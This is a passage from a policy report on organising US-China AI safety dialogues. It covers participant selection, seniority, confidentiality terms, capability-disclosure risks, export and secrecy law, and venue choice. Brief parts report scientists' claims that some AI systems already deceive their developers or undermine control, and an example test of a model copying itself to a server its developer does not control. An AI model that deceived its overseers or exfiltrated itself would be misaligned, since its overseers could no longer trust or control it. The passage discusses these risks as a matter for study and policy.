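Some sceptics stay away because they think attending would support a process that helps Beijing, and hosts may not invite them for fear of a quarrel. But many sceptics share the dialogues' goal and doubt the method. Kimmel's former officials thought that cooperation on AI risks was valuable, but mostly doubted that official talks would achieve it. They would be good people to invite, and they meet the requirement of wanting the problem solved.

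It helps to give sceptics a specific task. In a session on incident reports, for instance, a sceptic could list every way either government might abuse the reporting system, and the group could then try to fix the system. Someone who opposes all contact with China probably won't come, but may agree to send written questions.

China also has sceptics. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article claiming that Washington has conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A Chinese partner may hesitate to nominate someone who would say this to American guests. The convener can still ask for a short presentation of the argument, preferably by someone who finds it convincing.

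American delegations also need people whom both Democrats and Republicans will listen to. They may stay away because they fear looking soft on China or don't know the convener. A dialogue between American and Chinese party leaders that began in 2010 offers a precedent for overcoming this. It consistently included serving officers of both the Democratic and Republican National Committees, according to the EastWest Institute's *11th U.S.-China High-Level Political Party Leaders Dialogue*. Kelly and colleagues mention a more recent sign of interest, an April 2026 report that Senator Steve Daines, a Republican, would lead a bipartisan group from Congress to Shanghai and Beijing.

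Political parties don't choose officers for their knowledge of AI, so former congressional or White House staff would be more useful in a safety dialogue. The convener could appoint a Republican and a Democrat as co-chairs and ask each to suggest several names. This would probably work better than looking for one Republican after inviting everyone else.

### Younger researchers and women

Younger researchers may have worked with current models more recently than the people who usually represent their institutions, and they will still be working when many of today's regular participants have retired. Roberts says that both sides used the nuclear dialogues to interest a new generation in the subject. Pacific Forum placed members of its Young Leaders programme alongside some 80 experts, officials and officers at the August 2017 meeting in Beijing (Pacific Forum, 2018).

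Only one person on the three digital economy lists from 2023 to 2025 was an assistant professor, Jia Tianyu of Peking University, who attended in 2024 but not in 2025. Job titles are a poor guide to age, but junior people are easy to leave out because they lack government contacts and may not be able to pay for the trip. A convener can reserve one or two funded places for them on each side and ask them to present something rather than only take notes, so that the older participants learn what they know.

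The digital economy lists don't record sex either, so they can't show how many women attended. Guessing from names would be unreliable, especially when Chinese names are written in the Latin alphabet. There is no good evidence here that having more women would change what a US-China AI dialogue recommends. The stronger argument for inviting them is that an organiser who overlooks qualified women ends up with a weaker delegation. Qualified women can be found even among retired generals. Yao, for example, took part in the nuclear dialogues and wrote one of the main Chinese assessments of them.

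Recruiting through old contacts is likely to reproduce any existing gender imbalance in the military and in foreign policy. A week abroad is difficult for people caring for children or parents, who are often women. Evening drinks may also put people off. Organisers can ask each side to include at least one woman among its candidates for each role, help with the cost of care, and hold some social events at lunch. They should avoid inviting only one woman and asking her to speak about women.

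### Outside the capitals, and outside English

Much of the work on AI happens outside the two seats of government, Beijing and Washington. Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, and the biggest American developers are in California. The October 2025 delegation reflected this fairly well, since at least four of the sixteen Chinese delegates worked for institutions in Hangzhou, Shanghai or Shenzhen.

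A partner in the capital knows more people there, and may worry that an expert from another city won't have access to officials. The simplest remedy is to add a second partner in another city. In July 2025, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Harvard project on nuclear issues organised a Track 2 dialogue on strategic stability with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, according to the American Academy's *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). Two of the three guests on the Tsinghua podcast also work at Shanghai universities, so a Beijing institute can find such people. American organisers could likewise ask a Californian university to suggest participants.

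Holding a dialogue in English excludes people less visibly, because the Chinese partner has to choose people who can argue in the language, and they may not be the ones who know most about the subject. Guest and colleagues recognise that choosing fluent speakers can exclude promising participants. They suggest bringing translators who know the subject, including machine learning, but warn that waiting for a translation can make conversation harder.

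If interpreters translate each remark after the speaker finishes, a three-hour session contains only about an hour and a half of discussion. Simultaneous interpretation through headphones saves that time but needs equipment and more interpreters. Translating papers beforehand helps with either method.

Before the meeting, interpreters also need a glossary of AI terms, like the one the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote, and the names of participants who can explain a term during a break. The National Committee's December 2023 agreement recommended updating such a glossary regularly.

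### How many new people can a dialogue absorb?

The nuclear dialogues in Beijing had 29 participants in 2004 and more than 80 at their height. Yao remembers the period of growth after 2009 as the best of the series. By then, she says, the Chinese team covered nearly all of the country's nuclear policy and research community. So a large and varied group can still hold good discussions. But this group had the advantage of five years of smaller meetings and fairly stable relations between the two governments.

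Roberts saw a disadvantage later on. He thinks the series lost momentum partly because the group had to keep returning to basic topics for newcomers, though growing grievances and worsening relations also contributed. If one regular from each side briefed newcomers the day before, the main meeting could spend less time on the basics.

Group size also limits how much anyone can say. In six hours of discussion, 24 people get 15 minutes each, while 80 people get four and a half. Santoro and Gromoll found that breakout groups and tabletop exercises were especially good at getting Chinese participants to speak freely. A bigger dialogue should spend much of its time in small groups, and organisers should make sure the regulars don't all sit together.

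Access to government is the hardest thing to give up when widening the group. Replacing a former official whom ministers trust with a young engineer may improve the discussion but leave nobody to report it to the government. A dialogue can avoid that choice by keeping a small core of regulars and inviting others to the sessions where they are needed. The first extra places should go to a model evaluator and someone from a company safety team, because without them the group can't tell whether its proposals would work. The next should go to a sceptic. Each new person will make the conversation a little more guarded at first, so adding two or three at a time is probably enough.

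## How senior should participants be, and how close to government?

A group that adds model evaluators and engineers still needs people whom officials will listen to, and organisers usually look for them by inviting the most senior people they can get. But "senior" can refer to rank (having held high office), access (being able to reach people in power) or expertise (knowing the subject very well), and many people have only one of these.

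Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Chen Xin, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, both signed the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in September 2024. Robinson had the higher rank and Chen presumably knew more about AI, but neither had an obvious route to the White House or the Chinese leadership. Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who went to Khrushchev for Kennedy, had access without high office or training in physics. Founders Pledge suggests recruiting personal friends of a president for such access.

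One side in a dialogue may have more expertise while the other has better access to policymakers. Founders Pledge cites Evangelista's finding that, at times during the Cold War, American scientists knew the risks in detail but had little part in policymaking, while Soviet scientists knew less but had better access. Few people have both expertise and access. One who does is the Chinese AI expert Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. That July, he warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

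### Former officials and retired officers

Former officials are well placed to pass messages to government because they know whom to tell. DefenseScoop reports that before the May 2024 round in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and was due to meet them again afterwards. An unnamed former official on the team said that people like Jack Shanahan, a retired general, can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, but could only hope that the Chinese participants did the same.

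Meeting with officials before the dialogue may matter more than informal conversation over a beer. A team that asks officials what they want to know can bring back answers, which officials are more likely to read than an unrequested report.

Shanahan had run the Pentagon's AI centre until 2020, so he also had expertise that most former ambassadors and generals lack. They can explain how their government would react to an AI accident, but not how to test whether a fault caused it.

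### Eminent scientists

The web page of the scientists' series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 47 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories aren't scientists. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Ong Chen Hui, who works for Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice, so the series is slightly more official than the term Track 2 implies.

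The table also draws on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | What the signatories called for | Reported contact with policymakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | None, though it came just before Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI systems must never cross | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
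| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | Policymakers joined on the second day |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Required safety tests and monitoring, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

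The scientists built on their earlier statements. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they promised to add to the list of red lines at later meetings. Six months later, in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they said developers should have to show their national authorities that a system won't cross such lines. In Shanghai they focused on evidence that some systems already deceive their developers or undermine the developers' control.

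The London statement addressed a more immediate threat. Its signatories warned that, within a year, people with very little capacity of their own could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate a response. They also proposed a legal agreement on how dangerous a model's cyber abilities must be before developers have to test it and delay its release. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text.

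Eminent scientists can get meetings in China. After the Beijing dialogue, they presented the red lines to officials and to company heads including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic, but officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings around the Shanghai conference. The series' web page describes no such meetings in Washington, perhaps because no dialogue has taken place in the United States.

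The effect of the statements is harder to judge. About a month after the London meeting, Bessent said the new official dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That closely matches the scientists' request, but American officials had many other reasons to worry about hackers and terrorists. A Treasury briefing paper that cited the scientists' statement would be much better evidence of their influence.

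Scientists can also agree on proposals that negotiators would find very difficult. In Venice, the signatories suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global safety standards. A trade negotiator would probably have asked who decides whether a country has met the standards, and how to persuade Beijing that the condition isn't another chip restriction.

### Working-level specialists

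Working-level specialists do the testing, research or drafting themselves, and they can spend much longer on a single question than a former minister would want to. They may also find it easier to talk to each other. Guest and colleagues cite Peter Jones, who thinks a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock in a larger meeting because they have done the same job.

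The Thailand series shows why an AI dialogue needs this kind of detail. The unnamed former official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles. The group then acted out a scenario in which a faulty algorithm caused one fictional country's weapon to kill another's pilot. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon had already done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency.

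The weakness of inviting specialists is that they may have no one in government expecting their advice, and may be unable to change even what their own employer does. Sam Bowman, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, signed the Venice statement. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing one. Zhang could presumably order changes at his company, while Bowman would have to persuade others at his. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make such limits clear, because participants may otherwise feel deceived when another participant's institution acts against what that person said.

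Some specialists respond to the lack of access by convening dialogues themselves. Scott Singer, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who works on AI safety and China's AI policy, convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Serving officials

The main advantage of a Track 1.5 dialogue is that serving officials attend, so nobody has to brief them afterwards. One example is the dialogue run by the Asia Society and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles the party's relations with foreign political parties. It began in 2023 and met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that about 40 people attended, including officials from Chinese government departments and local governments. The day before, the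 American delegates raised the risks of AI, among other subjects, with Wang Huning, China's top political adviser, whom few Track 2 groups could get to meet.

The officials seem to have been mostly or entirely Chinese. Global Times reports that government officials from both countries took part, but its detailed list includes officials only on the Chinese side. The Americans came from "strategic and business circles" and included John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees. If the list is right, the Americans could speak directly to Chinese officials, but they had to relay anything they learned to Washington themselves.

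The dialogue was also very broad, covering political trust, trade, science and technology as well as AI. Global Times reports no specific proposal on AI and calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same words it uses for the June 2024 meeting. Something more useful may have happened in private. But officials have to defend their government's position in front of colleagues, so a large meeting like this is better for finding out whether Beijing wants to discuss a subject than for working out the details.

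### The two sides are not equally close to government

Even when a meeting excludes officials, Chinese participants are on average closer to their government than American ones. Guest and colleagues say this is because the Chinese government has more political influence over universities and companies and is more involved in developing advanced AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, builds advanced models with money from the central and city governments. Its chairman, director and founding chairman have all signed statements of the International Dialogues. It's hard to say whether the head of such a body is a scientist, an executive or something close to an official.

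Founders Pledge goes further and says that Chinese participants attend only with the party's permission. It finds the term "Track 1.5" of little use because many Track 2 meetings already work that way in practice.

Participants' closeness to government affects how much each side can learn from what the other says. Suppose a Chinese professor says that China might share test results after an AI accident. The professor probably wouldn't say so if Beijing had ruled it out, so the Americans learn that the idea is at least permissible. If an American professor says the same about the United States, the Chinese side learns almost nothing about Washington's position, because American professors often contradict their government. But if the Chinese professor repeats official policy, the Americans learn little about what the professor thinks, because the professor would probably say it whether or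 not they believed it.

The Chinese side has good reason to want former officials in the American delegation. Independent American academics may speak more freely, but they can't tell Chinese participants much about what the US government would accept.

Americans can also read too much into what they hear. Jones once ran a meeting in which each group thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's orderly. Each was waiting for the other to act first, and they made progress only after he pointed this out. An American who assumes that every Chinese remark comes from the leadership could make the same mistake.

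Chinese participants disagree with each other, even in public. At a January 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. He stressed that this was his own opinion. Xiao Qian replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed the opposite, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). AGI is a much safer subject to disagree about than Taiwan. Organisers can ask their Chinese partner in advance which questions are still open in Beijing, and spend most of the meeting on those.

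### How organisers respond

The most common approach is to match participants by rank. Founders Pledge cites a RAND report that stresses inviting people of equivalent rank, and adds that important guests on one side tend to attract important guests on the other. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre. By January 2025, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, had led the American team for about two years. Their former ranks are similar enough that neither government would take offence.

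A participant's rank doesn't always have an equivalent in the other country. At the Asia Society dialogue, the main Chinese speaker was Liu Haixing, who runs the governing party's International Department. The United States has no governing party with a department like his. In such cases it makes more sense to match people by what they could do the week after the dialogue, such as brief a minister or change a company's testing rules.

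Organisers can also keep official statements from taking over the meeting. Founders Pledge suggests that Chinese participants read statements partly because formal sessions are easy to monitor, and participants may need to show that they have given the official position. In a side conversation, they can choose what to report. Banning statements could therefore make participants more nervous, so it is better to give each side a short opening slot or to collect the statements in writing beforehand.

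In the early rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua series, each team sent the other memos in advance. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, thinks the best ones explained how AI systems fail. Each side could see that the other understood the dangers, which weakened the argument that safeguards were pointless because the rival would ignore them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote hypothetical scenarios to get participants beyond their prepared remarks. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. Meserole thinks the dinners also helped.

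Another method is to pair a senior figure with a specialist. Kahl knows how the Pentagon makes policy, and Meserole and Schneider brought knowledge of AI and war games. In a discussion of post-accident reports, someone like Kahl could say whether the Pentagon would release a test record, and an engineer could say whether the record would prove anything. The engineer should speak before the former official, or the other participants may treat the engineer as an aide.

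Junior meetings can do work that senior ones have no time for. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams set up a working group on terminology. Dong Ting, a newer member from the Tsinghua centre, joined it in September 2023, and its glossary came out the following August. She says the group tried to find out where the two sides agreed and why they defined a phrase such as "meaningful human control" differently. The Tsinghua centre also has a pool of nearly 30 experts, who meet among themselves and contribute even when they can't attend a round. This arrangement lets more people take part, but someone senior has to read the junior group's work and be willing to defend it to officials.

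### As senior as possible?

There is a reasonable case for inviting the most senior people available. They attract other important people, officials return their calls, and their presence suggests that the meeting matters. If the purpose is to get both governments to notice a neglected danger, Yoshua Bengio or a former defence secretary will probably achieve more than five excellent engineers.

The case for including senior people is weaker when the purpose is to solve a technical problem, because junior people may not correct them. If a retired general says that a testing standard would work, a young researcher from the same delegation may keep quiet about its flaws. An organiser who sees everyone defer to one person learns something useful about the delegation, but may not hear what its other members think. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI dialogues. Asking for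 written comments before the senior people speak is a simple precaution.

Famous people are also busy, and other organisers want them. In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Singapore held an international scientific exchange on AI safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 people on the steering committee for the resulting report. Seven had signed statements of the International Dialogues, and an eighth, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had attended the Shanghai meeting.

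This hasn't stopped the most eminent participants from coming back. All four founders of the International Dialogues were in London, two and a half years after the first meeting. They may make time because they feel responsible for the series. A guest who doesn't is more likely to fly in for the opening and leave before the difficult session. Staff can help by going to the participants. The Safe AI Forum organises the series, and in March 2026 its head, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss safety with Yao and his colleagues.

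Former officials also lose access as their old colleagues leave government. If a quarter of those colleagues left each year, fewer than a third would remain after four years. A change of administration can remove most of the political appointees at once. Kahl served under Biden, and Trump took office ten days after Kahl introduced the January 2025 webinar. Kahl kept his rank and expertise, but many of the people he had worked with lost their jobs. Retired officers may keep their access longer because more of their contacts are career staff.

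Former cabinet members and their deputies are easiest to recruit just after they leave office, but that is often when their party has lost power and they have the least access to government. They can still be worth inviting, since they know how decisions get made and may return to office in a few years. The delegation then also needs someone who can reach the current administration, and that person may be much less senior. In late 2026, with the Treasury leading the AI talks, a mid-level official who left the Treasury last year might be more useful than a retired four-star general.

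## What must be agreed before people will attend and speak freely?

A former Treasury official may worry about how attending would look when they next apply for a government job. An engineer will need their employer's permission, and a professor in Beijing may wonder which other guests will write a report afterwards. Organisers can address most of these concerns in a page of terms sent with the invitation. If they wait until the first morning, the most worried people will already have declined.

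### Who may repeat what?

Participants in a Track 2 dialogue speak for themselves, and Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators say so. Saying so reassures officials who might otherwise think the participants are making foreign policy without permission.

The usual rule for remarks is the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who attended. People often forget the last part, but an organiser who publishes the guest list breaks the Rule unless the participants have agreed to an exception.

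In a small group, even a vague description can identify someone. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists 24 delegates, only one of them from a semiconductor trade association. If another delegate quoted "someone from a chip trade association", any reader could quickly find that person's name in the list.

When the Chatham House Rule isn't strict enough, Chatham House may hold an event "off the record" instead. Some people think that phrase means nobody may repeat anything, while others think it only rules out quoting people by name. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations calls its digital economy discussions off the record and still publishes what the two sides agreed. It is safer to write out what participants may do than to rely on either label.

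The terms also need to cover briefings to governments. Read literally, the Chatham House Rule stops an American participant from telling the State Department who attended. But organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect each other to brief officials, and Guest and colleagues think hiding the guest list from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

It is harder to decide whether briefings may link names to remarks. An official learns little from hearing that "a Chinese expert" is open to sharing test results without knowing whether the expert advises a ministry, but a speaker who expects to be named will be more careful. A reasonable compromise is to let participants tell their own government who attended, but require them to get a speaker's permission before attributing a remark.

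None of these rules protects people from their own delegation. A Chinese scholar who criticises a policy may have more to fear from a Chinese colleague's report than from an American's, and an American who hopes to return to government faces a similar risk. Organisers can't solve this by rewording the rules, but they can leave time for people to talk in pairs.

### Should organisers publish names and a readout?

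The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations publishes a detailed readout, or written summary of the meeting, along with the delegates' names and jobs. Readers can see who took part in a dialogue that recommended, for example, that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

The same document records concessions from both sides. The American side recognised that China's controls on rare earths affect the US semiconductor and defence industries, and the Chinese side acknowledged that such controls could reduce China's market share. The document doesn't name the delegates who made these points, but it lists only eight Americans, so a critic could easily blame all of them.

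Much less is public about the dialogue on military AI that met in Thailand. A former official on the American team described its work to DefenseScoop without being named, perhaps as a condition of speaking. Outsiders can't tell from this account how many participants supported the group's draft standards, but the confidentiality may have made it easier for participants to discuss failures.

Guest and colleagues give several reasons to publish a readout. Participants can gain credibility when others see them working on safety, and the readout can point researchers and donors to unsolved problems. It can also show each country that experts in the other are worried, which removes an excuse for skipping precautions.

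The best-known example in favour of openness is the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists met to agree on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and they let journalists attend. The main organiser, Paul Berg, thought this made the recommendations more legitimate, according to Guest and colleagues, who cite a 2015 study by Katja Grace. It kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted the recommendations.

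Berg's view is plausible, but the scientists at Asilomar had less to fear from publicity than participants in a US-China dialogue, because most came from the United States and its allies. Guest and colleagues count 86 participants from American institutions and 53 from elsewhere, only five of them from the Soviet Union. The health agencies also had a direct use for laboratory guidelines, so they might have adopted them without press coverage.

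Fear of publicity can keep officials away from a dialogue. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse officials of dealing with communist stooges. Secrecy from the government wasn't the issue, since the administration could find out who attended.

Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers name only the participants who would benefit from it and say that the list is incomplete. A famous scientist may want the attention, while a company engineer may not. However, a partial list invites people to guess who is missing, and a readout with few names may attract less attention.

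For a new series, a private readout for both governments is probably enough, because the aim is to reach officials and the participants don't yet trust each other. The two conveners should write it together, in both languages. If the group later wants to issue a public warning or proposal, it can agree on a separate text and ask each person whether to include their name.

### How can a conversation about safety leak knowledge?

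IAPS calls the spread of knowledge about building more dangerous systems "proliferation". It uses "unintended capabilities disclosure" for revealing how capable a country's systems are when its government wants to keep this secret.

Someone can reveal a capability without mentioning it. Suppose an engineer says her company has just started testing whether its model can help design a virus. She has only described a precaution, but her listeners may conclude that the model has become good at biology. They could draw a similar conclusion from a sudden increase in safeguards, or from a delegation that keeps talking about cyberattacks. Such guesses may be wrong, as IAPS points out, and the meeting would then have created an unfounded fear.

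Governments have practical reasons to care about what participants reveal. A rival that learns that a country has strong cyber defences can invest in better attacks, and one that learns that an AI system in critical infrastructure is unreliable knows where to strike. A rival that is surer of a country's military abilities may also act more boldly.

It is less clear whether disclosure makes countries race to build more powerful AI. IAPS compares two mathematical models. In one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disclosing more information makes a race more dangerous. In the other, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if "decisiveness" is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Both models rest on strong assumptions, including that each developer acts as a single, consistent decision-maker, so they can't settle the question.

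Tests for dangerous capabilities are especially hard to discuss safely. A tester wants to know the most a model can do, and a model that fails when asked plainly may succeed after further training or with a better prompt. So the tester's method can also show others how to get more out of their own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the harmless example of telling language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their results on many tasks. A good test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

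Still, it's easy to overestimate how much more rivals would learn from a dialogue. Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, while those who think it should stay secret will probably keep quiet at a dialogue too. The main exception is work that a researcher is willing to discuss but hasn't published yet. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking participants to check unpublished material with their employers first.

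### Which topics are safe enough?

IAPS looked for topics that would be useful to discuss and unlikely to leak much. The table gives its reasoning.

| Topic | Why the risk is low | What to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' safety practices, such as outside audits | People can compare lessons without technical secrets | How an audit works on a particular private model |
| National regulation | The discussion can stick to public rules | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
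| International institutions and red lines | These are mainly questions of policy | Results of private experiments |
| Keeping dangerous AI from other countries and groups | Success would reduce proliferation overall | How companies protect their model weights |
| How accidents and misuse could happen | Published research offers plenty to discuss | New problems found in private systems |
| Some technical safety methods | They do little to make a model more useful | Details that depend on a particular system |
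| Tests of whether a model could evade human oversight | A rival would struggle to use this ability as a weapon | Tests of offensive abilities, such as weapons knowledge |

The technical methods include detecting unusual behavior in AI systems, discouraging systems from seeking power, and keeping them safe when they interact. The last seems especially suitable for joint work, because neither country controls all the systems that may interact. Methods for preventing misuse need more care, because China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons might also help to block political criticism.

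The last row of the table is the least convincing. IAPS gives the example of a model copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. The model might have to break into the server to do that, and breaking in is also an offensive ability. IAPS acknowledges that tests of this kind could help people build better AI agents. It wrote in May 2024, when agents could do much less, so organisers should now treat the technical details of these tests as sensitive.

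Bucknall and colleagues studied joint research between rivals, which carries more kinds of risk than conversation does. A project could advance AI for everyone, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets outside AI, such as details of a country's digital infrastructure. A partner could also plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in jointly built software.

They judged that it would be easier to cooperate on shared protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim that someone has already made, so it need not reveal much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model.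 But an inspector who visited a data centre might also see its security systems.

The two publications broadly agree about protocols and about tests of offensive abilities, but their agreement counts for less because they aren't fully independent. Saad Siddiqui, whom IAPS thanks for his input, helped lead the 2025 paper, and an IAPS researcher co-wrote it. Neither publication measured how much knowledge has leaked through actual dialogues.

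Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on a common definition of an "AI incident" and on what people should report, and to whom. This is one of the safest topics, because participants can use publicly reported accidents and invented scenarios. It also seems to be one of the most useful, because the two governments need this for their new incident channel.

Technical details are sometimes worth sharing. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. But the US government made that decision, and Track 2 participants shouldn't make similar decisions for their governments.

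### What does the law forbid, and what do people fear it forbids?

The Logan Act (18 U.S.C. § 953) makes it a crime for US citizens to deal with a foreign government or its agents without US authority, but only if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. This is narrower than the ban on all private diplomacy that some Americans worry about. The maximum prison sentence is three years, but prosecutors are known to have charged only two people, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither.

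Comparing definitions of an AI incident with a Chinese professor seems far from this offence, but advising a Chinese official on how to defeat American chip controls would be much closer.

Export controls are more likely to cause problems. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. If an American tells a Chinese visitor controlled technical details, that can count as an export and need a licence, even in an informal conversation in the United States. The regulations don't cover published information, so people can discuss public papers and test results. But sharing something in a closed meeting doesn't count as publishing it.

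Organisers should check guests' employers against the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In 2025 the department added Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Meeting someone from a listed organisation isn't illegal, but giving them unpublished code or even ordinary equipment may require a licence. Dialogues on military AI face stricter arms-export rules, which can cover help with designing or testing a weapon.

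Chinese participants face broader and less predictable laws. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, covers secrets on subjects including major policy decisions, diplomacy, and science and technology. People in posts that involve secrets need approval to travel abroad. The law also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The Anti-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends to other documents and data that concern national security and interests.

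These laws don't forbid Chinese scholars from discussing published policies or research with foreigners. But a scholar may not know whether an account of a debate inside a ministry counts as a secret, and the authorities could later decide that it does. The fear is therefore reasonable even when the conversation turns out to be legal, and an American who keeps pressing for such details is asking the scholar to take a risk.

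China's Data Security Law matters when a dialogue uses actual data, such as records of AI incidents. Companies may need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Under rules from March 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt from several export procedures if it contains no important data or personal information. Participants can avoid most of the problem by using published or invented examples.

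An employer can forbid things that the law allows. Company staff usually have confidentiality agreements, and former officials must still protect classified information. An invitation should therefore give guests enough detail to ask their employers for permission. The organiser shouldn't advise guests to attend "privately" to avoid asking, because they could lose their jobs.

Attending can also damage a participant's career even if it breaks no rules. Guest and colleagues warn that some people may see contact with a rival as treacherous. Founders Pledge quotes a Reagan administration official who called Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Organisers can't prevent such accusations, but they can give each participant a short public explanation of the dialogue's purpose, donors and rules.

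### Terms to send with an invitation

An organiser could adapt these terms, after lawyers in both countries have checked them:

1. Participants speak for themselves. Nothing they say commits a government or employer.
2. Participants may use what they hear, but may not identify the speaker by name, employer or description.
3. Participants may tell their own government who attended and what the group discussed. They need a speaker's permission to attribute a remark.
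4. The conveners will publish a participant's name only with written consent, and will say if a published list is incomplete.
5. The conveners will send both governments the same private readout. They will publish a statement only if the group approves the English and Chinese texts.
6. Participants will share only information that is public or that they have permission to share. They will not discuss classified information, state secrets, the abilities of unreleased models or methods for bringing out dangerous abilities.
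7. Anyone may decline a question or ask to change the subject without giving a reason.
8. The conveners will send the agenda, guest list and names of donors at least six weeks ahead, so that participants can consult their employers.
9. Nobody may record the sessions. The conveners will send separate advice on travel and devices.
10. The conveners may exclude anyone who breaks these terms from future meetings.

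## Where should the dialogue meet, and should other countries take part?

The conveners can promise that they and their guests won't record the sessions, but that promise doesn't bind the host country's border officers, police or intelligence services. The choice of place therefore affects who comes and what they are willing to say.

### What makes a place neutral?

Peter Jones, the Track 2 scholar, recommends meeting on neutral ground, in a comfortable, easily reached place where participants can share meals and go on excursions. Guest and colleagues, who adapt his advice for AI safety, describe neutral ground as a place that no one sees as giving either side more symbolic control.

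For a US-China dialogue, organisers can test this with four questions:

- Can either government keep a guest out by refusing a visa?
- Can either government control the publicity?
- Can either government easily listen in?
- Will either delegation look as if it has come to ask for a favour?

Americans who fly to Beijing and wait to hear whether a minister will see them can look as if they are asking for a favor, even if the Chinese side wanted the meeting just as much.

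Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua has regularly met in "neutral countries". One of these is Germany, a US ally in NATO, so "neutral" seems to mean only that neither delegation is at home. The teams met in Munich in February 2024 and returned a year later with nearly 40 people, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). The next round, in Dubai in November 2025, had more than 30 (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). The teams met in Munich again in February 2026, with over 40 people (CISS, 2026).

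Munich has a practical advantage because its annual security conference already attracts officials and experts from both countries. Fu Ying and the president of Brookings, Cecilia Rouse, both spoke at the 2025 round. The Tsinghua centre had held its China-Europe dialogue in the city the day before, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so anyone attending both needed only one trip. This convenience may explain the larger attendance in Munich, but three approximate counts aren't enough to confirm it.

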